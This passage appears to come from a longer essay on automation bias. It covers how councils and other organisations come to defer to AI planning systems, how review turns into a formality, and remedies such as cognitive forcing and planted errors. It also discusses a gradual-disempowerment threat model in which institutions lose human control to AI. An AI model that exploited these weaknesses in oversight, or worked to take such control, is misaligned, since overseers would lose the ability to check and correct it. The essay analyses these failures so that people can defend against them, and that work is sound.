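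Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Hauswald argued in 2025 that it can be one in a functional sense, because users and systems differ in knowledge much as laypeople and experts do. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) had disputed earlier claims of this kind, arguing that high accuracy doesn't amount to genuine expertise. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, claiming that a language model cannot deserve trust because it has no internal means of testing, withdrawing or defending a claim.

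Raz's argument, however, requires only that an authority be reliable, and Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. The council can find out how often a demand forecast is right without settling whether the system has beliefs. The sceptics' objection matters more when a forecast fails. A human engineer can usually say which assumption was wrong and revise it, but a language model may give an equally plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the figure.

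### Errors shared by many cities

Deferring to an AI planning system can be reasonable for one city but create a risk for a whole region. Suppose nine cities draw water from the same river and need to know whether it will run low in the next ten years. Each has an engineer who is right 70 per cent of the time, and the engineers' errors are independent. The AI system is right 90 per cent of the time. A city that follows the system instead of its engineer reduces its chance of error from 30 to 10 per cent, so each city has good reason to follow it.

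But if all nine cities defer to the planner, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will all be wrong. If they relied on their own engineers instead, that chance would be 0.3^9, or about 0.002 per cent. On average, two or three cities would be wrong, and they could perhaps buy water from the others, but no city has water to sell when all nine run short at once.

If the engineers simply adopt the system's answer, their nine reports contain no more evidence than one, and the cities also lose a good second opinion. If the engineers judged independently, a majority of them would be right about 90 per cent of the time, as often as the system. Real engineers share textbooks and rainfall data, so their majority would do somewhat worse. The cities could follow the system and still have their engineers record independent estimates, so they would know if most of the engineers disagreed with it.

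### Deferring about means and about ends

Raz's argument assumes that the source is right more often. People can check this for forecasts by counting correct predictions, but it is much harder to say what being right would mean for the question of whether a city should prefer housing or parkland.

Suppose the system scores two uses of a site from 0 to 100. Plan A scores 80 for housing and 20 for parkland, and Plan B scores 50 and 70. If housing has weight w and parkland has weight 1 − w, Plan A ranks higher when

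80w + 20(1 − w) > 50w + 70(1 − w)

which means that w must be above 0.625. With a weight of 0.7 the system recommends Plan A, and with 0.6 it recommends Plan B. Every score could be accurate and the ranking would still depend on the weight. If the developers chose the weight, or the system inferred it from other cities' plans, the council has handed over a decision about what matters to its residents, and the system's forecasting record gives no reason to do that.

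Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that human experts' opinions also often include values from outside their field. For example, a hydrologist who recommends a reservoir may have assumed that the city should pay to withstand the worst drought in a century, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide that.

Deference about values is sometimes reasonable. Lackey describes someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. She may do better to take the colleague's word than to weigh it against her own biased judgement. The member for the valley might likewise ask a colleague's opinion because he knows he is too close to the farmers. But he would need evidence that the colleague judges such matters well, and accurate water forecasts aren't evidence of that. Even good judgement wouldn't entitle the colleague, or the system, to decide for the city.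 Residents elected the whole council to do that and can vote it out. A system might usefully predict how residents would vote on the park, but even an accurate prediction wouldn't give it their authority.

The council also can't just choose the ends and leave the means to the system, because means affect people too. If the goal is a secure water supply within six years, the system may recommend forcing the farmers to sell. The council could defer to it on whether forced sales would be quicker than negotiation, but would still have to decide whether to force anyone. The council might also change its goal. If the reservoir turned out to cost three times as much as expected, the members could reasonably accept some rationing in dry years instead.

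### What is wrong with automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system far outperforms people on tasks that they can't verify or that would take too long to assess. They object to strong automation bias, where someone follows the machine despite knowing of contrary evidence. They regard failing to consult the evidence as closer to negligence.

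In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38 they replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one, which suggests that the AI was not the better judge in these disagreements. The figures leave out disagreements in which the experts kept their own assessment, so they don't show how accurate the experts would have been if they had always followed the AI.

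People may also defer to advice because it is labelled as coming from an AI. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate in a game. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice to cooperate was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

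Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong bias can undermine a person's autonomy. They imagine a radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees that it has irregular edges and knows the patient has smoked heavily, both warning signs. If he concludes that the nodule probably isn't benign but still discharges the patient without follow-up, he acts against his own belief. They concede that this argument fails if he is unsure of his judgement and trusts the system more, since his action then fits his beliefs. But they think someone who keeps deferring while errors accumulate may no longer be properly exercising his capacity to revise his beliefs.

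The radiologist would do better to order another scan than to overrule the system or discharge the patient. If he and the system were as reliable as the engineer and her system, with independent errors, the system would probably be right. But there would still be a 21 per cent chance that it had missed a cancer, which is too high to send the patient home without another scan, even if he trusts the system more than himself.

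Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that when the stakes are high, decision-makers owe the people affected a justification based on the facts of their own case, and that it isn't enough to say the system has usually been right. In the debate over autonomous weapons, some philosophers hold that a human must make decisions to kill because a machine can't appreciate the value of a life. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a human who merely approves the machine's choice doesn't meet this requirement.

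One could object that the people affected mainly want the right decision. A patient might prefer an accurate machine to a doctor who thinks for himself and makes more mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues can accept much of this, because they allow the doctor to follow the system after critical reflection, as long as he treats its answer as open to challenge and takes responsibility for accepting it. The council could cite the system's good record to the farmers as its reason for believing the forecast of a water shortage. But it couldn't use that record to explain why they should lose their farms so that city households can avoid rationing.

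## How organisations turn review into a formality

A council that must give its residents a reason for flooding a valley will usually have an official review the planning system's recommendation before the vote. But the council can arrange her work so that she would approve the plan whether or not it was sound, which makes her review a formality. This can happen even if she is competent and wants to do the job well.

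### What a missed error costs the reviewer

In the earlier example, a check on a well field found half of all serious errors, saved the city £1 million when it found one, and was worth £5,000 to the city on average. If the official who decides whether to order the check skips it and a serious error gets through, the city loses £1 million and she may lose a promotion. If losing the promotion would be as bad for her as losing £100,000, a tenth of the city's loss, the check is worth only £500 to her.

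Suppose the hydrologist's £2,000 fee comes out of her department's budget, and she minds that as much as if it were her own money. She will then order the check only if she thinks the chance of an error is above

£2,000 / (0.5 × £100,000) = 0.04

or 4 per cent, which is ten times the threshold that suits the city.

The council could try to fix this by holding her accountable for her decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a 2000 study of students that automation bias was lower among those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Imposed accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier's study, but they may have felt accountable already, whereas the students had little at stake until the experimenters made them accountable. Wilkins notes that most research on accountability concerns people working with other people, so there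 is little evidence to settle the question.

What the official is accountable for probably also matters. If her manager asks every week whether the plan will be ready for the vote but never asks what she found in the well logs, more accountability could make her check the plan less.

### Why agreeing is safer than objecting

Many procedures require an official to give written reasons for overruling a system but not for following it. Suppose the water engineer thinks there is a chance q that the system's estimate is wrong. She will receive blame F if she follows it and it is wrong, and blame O if she overrules it and it was right. Overruling it brings her less blame on average only if

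q × F > (1 − q) × O

which means that q must be above O / (O + F). If both mistakes bring equal blame, she should overrule the system when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overruling it brings four times as much blame, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. An engineer who is 70 per cent sure that the estimate is wrong will then sign it, if all she wants is to avoid blame.

There are reasons to expect such a gap. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Signing what the system recommends can feel like inaction, although the council may drill a dry well as a result. An engineer who follows the system also shares the blame with its developer and everyone else who signed.

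Some armed forces have made the machine's answer the default. In 2003, errors in the identification system of the American Patriot missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) say in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that established practice favoured the automated settings, which made the accidents more likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats organisations as a source of automation bias alongside users and technical design.

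Habitually overruling machines can be just as deadly. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the airliner down.

An organisation can also influence its staff by certifying a system. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. Participants then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still being tested and trained. People changed their answers to follow the AI about 1.7 percentage points more often when it was described as extensively tested and trained, although the experimenters had decided at random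 whether the advice was right.

People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some of these changes were improvements, so the figures don't measure over-reliance directly. But they give a council some reason to doubt that a little familiarity with AI will make its staff more sceptical.

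Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They estimated that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Military training may have helped the cadets, but they also did better in the practice rounds and took the survey three years later than the public. Because the survey tested individuals, it couldn't measure the errors that result when staff are under standing orders to trust a system more than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues attribute those errors to the people who wrote the orders.

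### Reviewers who count on each other

A council that worries a single reviewer might be careless may appoint three. If each has a 50 per cent chance of finding a serious error and they work independently, all three will miss it only 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³). But each may relax because two others are checking. If that lowers each person's chance of finding the error to 20 per cent, all three will miss it 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), slightly more often than the 50 per cent for one careful reviewer.

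Skitka used the same kind of flight task as before to test whether a second person helps, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems.

Pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than students working alone. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the computer aid's six wrong instructions, or 54 per cent. If two people had checked independently, and either could have stopped the error, the rate for pairs should have been closer to 29 per cent (0.54²). The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, which left them less time to watch, so having a partner didn't necessarily make them less careful. But a second reviewer in a planning department will have other work too. Neither ordering participants to verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify"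 to each one reliably helped.

Reviewers who sign one after another have a further problem, because each can see who has already approved the plan. Suppose each reviewer's private view is right 70 per cent of the time, and the plan was equally likely to be good or bad to begin with. The first two approve it. The third has doubts, but she reasons that their two judgements outweigh her own, so she signs too. The fourth reviewer and everyone after him are in the same position.

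Economists call this an information cascade. Each person's reasoning is sound, but the later signatures add no evidence, and neither do the first two if those reviewers deferred to the system. There is a 9 per cent chance (0.3²) that the first two reviewers both approve a bad plan, after which the other eight sign too. If all ten judged it separately, the chance of ten approvals would be about six in a million. Anderson and Holt produced such cascades in a 1997 experiment in which people guessed in turn which of two urns a ball had come from. Participants often followed the earlier guesses even when their own ball suggested the other urn.

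### When output grows faster than review

Planning systems can also produce more than anyone has time to read. The best data on this come from software companies, where programmers submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff met the target in ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

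The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers, meanwhile, went from covering about 19 per cent to about 84 per cent. Because the total also grew, the shares alone can mislead. These are rough counts for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period:

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
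|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before and commented on more of it, but nine times as many changes were merged without any human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Nobody had told reviewers to be less thorough, but the company had set a target for output and none for review.

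After the company cut back on human reviews, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Programmers also weren't noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The automated reviewers may have been catching the serious errors that human reviewers used to catch, or many of the human reviews may already have been formalities. In either case, the company may have been right to reduce them.

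He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Reversals don't reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble until years later.

The decline also affected code written by people. Among pull requests by the same programmer in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. The cause seems to have been a general lack of time rather than a special trust in AI.

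*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers at 224 organisations working on AI wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code in June 2026 than in early 2024. The rate fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level on code with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent on other code. People in these organisations also reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, typically by about eight percentage points. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. Approval was fastest for contributors who had little responsibility for the code, although one would expect them to need the most scrutiny.

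### The person nearest the machine

A review that finds nothing can still be useful to an organisation, because the reviewer can be blamed if the system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest the machine may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

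One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and it returned control to them without warning.

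Reviewers who take the blame for bad decisions will check carefully if they have the time, the information and the authority to stop one. A junior planner with 400 pages to approve by Friday has none of these, however much she fears the consequences. The managers who could give her more time have less reason to do so because they bear less of the blame. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns of the opposite danger, that a computer aid can weaken its user's sense of responsibility. The planner may then not feel responsible for a decision until there is an inquiry into it.

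### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across Britain. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon's accounts showed, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. Those who couldn't pay, or had signed accounts they knew didn't balance, risked prosecution for theft or false accounting.

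The sub-postmasters had the strongest reason to check. They could count the cash in the till, but could do little to trace how Horizon had reached a different figure. Many later testified that helpline staff told them nobody else had reported such problems. Other branches had reported them, but each sub-postmaster could see only their own branch.

Some Fujitsu staff knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses and gains, according to *no ordinary scandal* (2025), an account of the public inquiry's first findings. But Post Office investigators commonly treated a shortfall on the screen as money someone had taken. The Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions itself, so no independent prosecutor reviewed those cases. English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that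 evidence.

By 2010 so many people had complained about Horizon that a senior manager wrote an internal report defending it. In the report, which the inquiry later examined, the manager argued against an independent review, partly because prosecutions might have to stop and courts might reopen old convictions if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system. Each conviction had therefore made it more damaging for the Post Office to discover an error. In 2013 outside accountants reported faults that had affected 76 branches, and a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office continued to defend Horizon until it lost a group case in the High Court in 2019.

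The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. The first volume of the inquiry's final report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves after being accused of wrongdoing. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The volume dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, and left much of the question of responsibility to later volumes.

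In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused serious harm. This is probably true, and it shows how hard it is to assign responsibility when each person did only part of the work. The sub-postmasters were the crumple zone. They took the blame, and some went to prison, because they worked most directly with the system, even though they had the least control over it.

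### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government developed an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared people's fortnightly income reports with tax records of their earnings over a longer period, often a year. When the two didn't match and the person gave no satisfactory explanation, the scheme spread the income from the tax records evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

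Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and concealed A$13,000 in all. The method worked for people with steady incomes, which many people on benefits don't have.

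Government staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, people had to find payslips that were sometimes years old, or accept the average. The department increased these reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, which was possible only because staff no longer examined each case properly.

Several groups could have stopped the scheme, and a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, which reported in 2023, traced why they didn't:

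- Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful without new legislation. The proposal that ministers considered in 2015 said that no new legislation was necessary.
- Front-line staff warned that the debts were wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017, but the scheme continued.
- Members of the tribunal that heard appeals set aside individual debts. The department didn't challenge those decisions in a higher court, where a ruling could have ended the practice, and went on averaging other people's incomes.
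- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017. The commission found that officials had misled his office about the legal advice.
- An outside law firm advised in 2018 that the method had no proper legal basis. Officials left its advice in draft.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then it had used the scheme, which the commission called "neither fair nor legal", to unlawfully claim about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

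Neither system was advanced AI. Horizon kept accounts, and the core of Robodebt was a division by 26, so people didn't have to think the machine was intelligent to rely on it. The two cases show that an organisation can go on acting on a machine's output for years after some of its own people know the output is unreliable. Checks existed, but the people who found errors needed others to stop the process, and those others had reasons not to listen. The cases can't show how people would treat a highly capable planner. They also can't show how often organisations behave this way, because both are famous for having gone so badly. A better planner would make fewer errors, but they would be harder to expose than Robodebt's, which could be exposed with a few old payslips.

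### Deference by whole societies

In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries whether they would cut the number of national legislators and give the seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were against. In China 75 per cent were in favour, and in the United States 60 per cent were opposed. The answers may reflect opinions of politicians more than opinions of AI, since someone who is angry with parliament can support the idea without having thought about which algorithm would be used or who would control it.

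A few governments have given AI systems official roles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant, as a minister responsible for public procurement, and said it would make tenders free of corruption. The United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026. How much officials defer to a system depends on whether anyone rejects its advice and what happens to those who do, which its title alone doesn't show.

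In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies could lose control of their institutions through ordinary incentives, without deciding to give it up and without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. They say that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, they argue, institutions have less need to serve people, and those that keep slower humans in the process fall behind competitors.

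To illustrate the pressure, suppose that careful review of a plan saves each of two neighbouring cities £5 million on average, but that if only one city reviews, it loses £8 million of investment to its faster neighbour. The city that reviews alone ends up £3 million worse off. Each city does better by skipping the review whatever its neighbour does, so both skip it and lose the £5 million that each could have had.

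*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while systems still make mistakes that people can catch, reviewers will still be worth paying for. Competition can also favour careful institutions, because a city that drills dry wells will lose investors too. This correction is weaker when errors take longer to show. A city that skipped its review could attract employers for years before anyone finds out that its reservoir is too small.

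## What makes people check again

Telling people to verify a machine's advice did little in Skitka's flight experiments. A council that wants its staff to catch a planning system's mistakes has to change how they work, and the right change depends on why they stopped checking. A reviewer initialling her 400th page needs different help from one who read the system's estimate before making her own.

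### Fewer approvals and planted errors

A reviewer with 40 hours for a plan with 1,000 recommendations can spend 2.4 minutes on each. If the council asks her to approve only the 20 decisions on which most of the money and land depend, she has two hours for each, but the other 980 recommendations go through without her approval. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which fits the idea that people check more important decisions more carefully. The council should choose the 20 itself, because a system that misjudges a risk may also leave it off the list. It should also add a few of the other recommendations at random.

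Planted errors help with a different problem, which is that people stop looking for things they almost never find. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into real baggage scans to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people searching for tools miss more of them when they are rare. In a 2007 study they tried several remedies, most of which failed. The one that worked was to give people short practice periods in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. Afterwards they missed fewer targets, even when targets were rare and there was no feedback. The practice made them more willing to report a target, so it probably also causes some extra false alarms.

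A council could plant 20 errors in a copy of its plan, for example by swapping two dates or deleting the step for buying water rights. Suppose the reviewers find 12 of these (60 per cent), along with six real errors. If the real errors are equally hard to find, the plan contained about 6 / 0.6 = 10 of them, and about four remain. The 60 per cent also gives the council an estimate of d, the chance that people notice an error, which it would otherwise have to guess. This estimate is probably too high, because the official who plants the errors can only think of ones she would recognise herself, and those are likely to be easier to spot than the real ones.

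### Committing to a view first

A reviewer who pays full attention can still let the system's answer replace her own reasoning. Cognitive forcing interrupts her and makes her think before she can accept the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds, or saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

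When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed its choice of ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people in the forcing groups. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People who worked without any AI picked it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three versions of forcing didn't differ reliably, so it is unclear whether deciding first works better than waiting. Waiting could also increase deference, since ScienceBlog reported that a short pause made the same chatbot answer seem more thoughtful.

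Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient in 57 per cent of questions with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Forcing led people to reject more of the AI's bad advice, but they seem to have rejected more of its good advice too. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions, so the overall averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right.

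Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that worked best, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. People in the forcing groups found the system more complex, but their average trust in it (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91) and their wish to use it often (3.62 against 3.78) were not reliably lower. The trade-off appears mainly as a correlation, in which participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. One would expect that under any design, because people who trust a system tend to follow its bad advice.

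They also concluded that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. This was true for the full task of choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on that task rose from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy such thinking and from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest. But the two groups gained about equally in spotting the right ingredient to remove.

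Forcing designs don't work in every setting. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three of them failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Each task came with an AI plan of up to six steps and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans had an error, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Others had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

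Participants who looked for assumptions accepted flawed plans least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from participants who just clicked "Proceed". The questions about assumptions didn't make the work feel harder, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. A council that asked its staff which exercise to keep might well keep the less effective one.

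A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw figures. Looking for assumptions was associated with less than half the odds of a correct verdict compared with no forcing (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002), although this group was the most accurate in the raw figures. The analysis also reverses the raw finding that people did worse on flawed plans. Both reversals would follow if the model had counted wrong verdicts as right ones, but Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss this. Until someone explains the reversals, the experiment is poor evidence that forcing either helps or harms people who review plans.

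Jovchevski and colleagues propose a "reflection machine", which questions the user about her decision instead of advising her, and "defeaters", which are reasons for doubt that the system shows alongside its recommendation. The council could get much of the same benefit without software if its water engineer wrote down her own estimates of demand, yield and cost before opening the plan. This might take her a week, but she would then know to look for errors where her estimates differ from the system's.

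### Stated uncertainty and practice with failures

Other remedies are meant to bring trust closer to the system's actual reliability. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were right. In one group, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems".

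People who saw the first-person phrases answered 72.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9 per cent of those who saw no expressions of doubt. The impersonal phrases had a smaller effect (67.9 per cent) that was not statistically reliable. People without the AI scored 74.2 per cent, so the first-person phrases undid most of the harm done by the AI's bad advice, but did not make people more accurate than they were without it. Willingness to use the system also fell, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which would help people if the system were wrong half the time but harm them if it were good.

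When the AI gave a wrong answer without such a warning, people in the first-person group were right 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for people who never saw warnings. When a wrong answer came with a warning, the first-person group was right 52.0 per cent of the time. Seeing occasional warnings may have made them warier of everything the system told them. This is some evidence against the worry that people will assume an answer without a warning has been verified, though one participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, he assumed it was correct most of the time.

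When the AI was right, a first-person warning lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent. So if an answer has a chance a of being right, the warning helps on average only if

8.4 × (1 − a) > 3.0 × a

which means that a must be below about 0.74. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the threshold is rough. But a system that attaches "I'm not sure" to every estimate in a plan, including those that are 95 per cent certain, will probably make its readers' decisions worse.

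The exact wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 per cent, "I'm pretty certain it's" 80 per cent and "I am certain it's" 96 per cent. Few developers would expect a 28-point difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain". In a plan, a number with a range, such as 60 million litres a day and probably between 45 and 70, leaves less room for interpretation.

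Experiencing a system's failures in training can change how much people trust it. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. Seeing a failure had an effect that a warning lacked, which partly answers Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions don't prevent automation bias. A council could have its staff review an old plan whose reservoir turned out too small. It should also show them the system's successes, to avoid the kind of aversion that Dietvorst found.

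### Sources, tests and second opinions

A council can also make each check take less effort. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions with the help of a language model that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its answer came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. The last column below is a calculation from their figures, for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and whose users behave in the same way:

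| What came with the answer | Users right when the model was right | Users right when the model was wrong | Users right overall, model right 50% of the time | Users right overall, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

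Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers. When the model was wrong, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question with sources and 0.89 minutes without them. With a much better model, sources and an explanation together would give the best results, because users would lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a link. Sources made people more confident even in wrong answers, and several participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. A plan with 600 footnotes that nobody opens could therefore be more dangerous than one with none. When the model was wrong, people who opened at least one link were still right only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent of those who had links and opened none. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate.

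Automatic tests avoid this problem because they run whether or not anyone feels like checking. A short program can compare each housing completion date with the date its water supply begins, which would catch the 4,000 homes due two years before their reservoir. Another can simulate the proposed reservoir using the last 50 years of rainfall and count the dry summers in which it empties. Such tests take skilled work to write, and they find only the errors that somebody thought of, so a test of dates would not reveal that the farmers haven't agreed to sell.

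The council could ask a second AI system to argue against the plan. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two language models argued for opposite answers and quoted passages from it. These people were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. However, one of the models was always arguing for the correct answer, whereas a critic told to attack every plan will find something to say against a sound one.

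In 2024, OpenAI's researchers trained a model to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. In another 2024 study, Lu, Wang and Yin found that people who always saw a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation over-relied on the AI less but rejected its good advice more. In some cases, letting people choose when to ask for the second opinion kept them from rejecting more good advice.

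People can also stop checking for themselves once a second system reviews the plan. Suppose a plan has ten errors and the council's staff normally find five. The council buys a critic that finds four-fifths of the errors it can detect, but it can't detect five of the ten because they come from faulty rainfall records that both systems use. It therefore finds four. If the staff keep checking as before, about three errors remain. If they leave the checking to the critic, six remain, one more than before the council bought it. A critic built by another company on other data would share fewer errors with the planner, though both might still have been trained on the same textbooks.

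### How the planning system itself should behave

Developers can build some of these remedies into the planning system. The most obvious is to have it mark the steps in which it has the least confidence, for the reviewer to check first. Whether this helps depends on what the system marks. In a 2023 study with 30 programmers, Vasconcelos and another group of colleagues highlighted parts of code written by a language model. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked words that a second model predicted they would change, but highlighting the words to which the first model had given the lowest probability didn't help. A planning system might assign low probability to the wording of a sentence about the reservoir and high probability to a wrong figure for its capacity, so marks based on raw probabilities may lead the engineer to check the wording instead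 of the figure.

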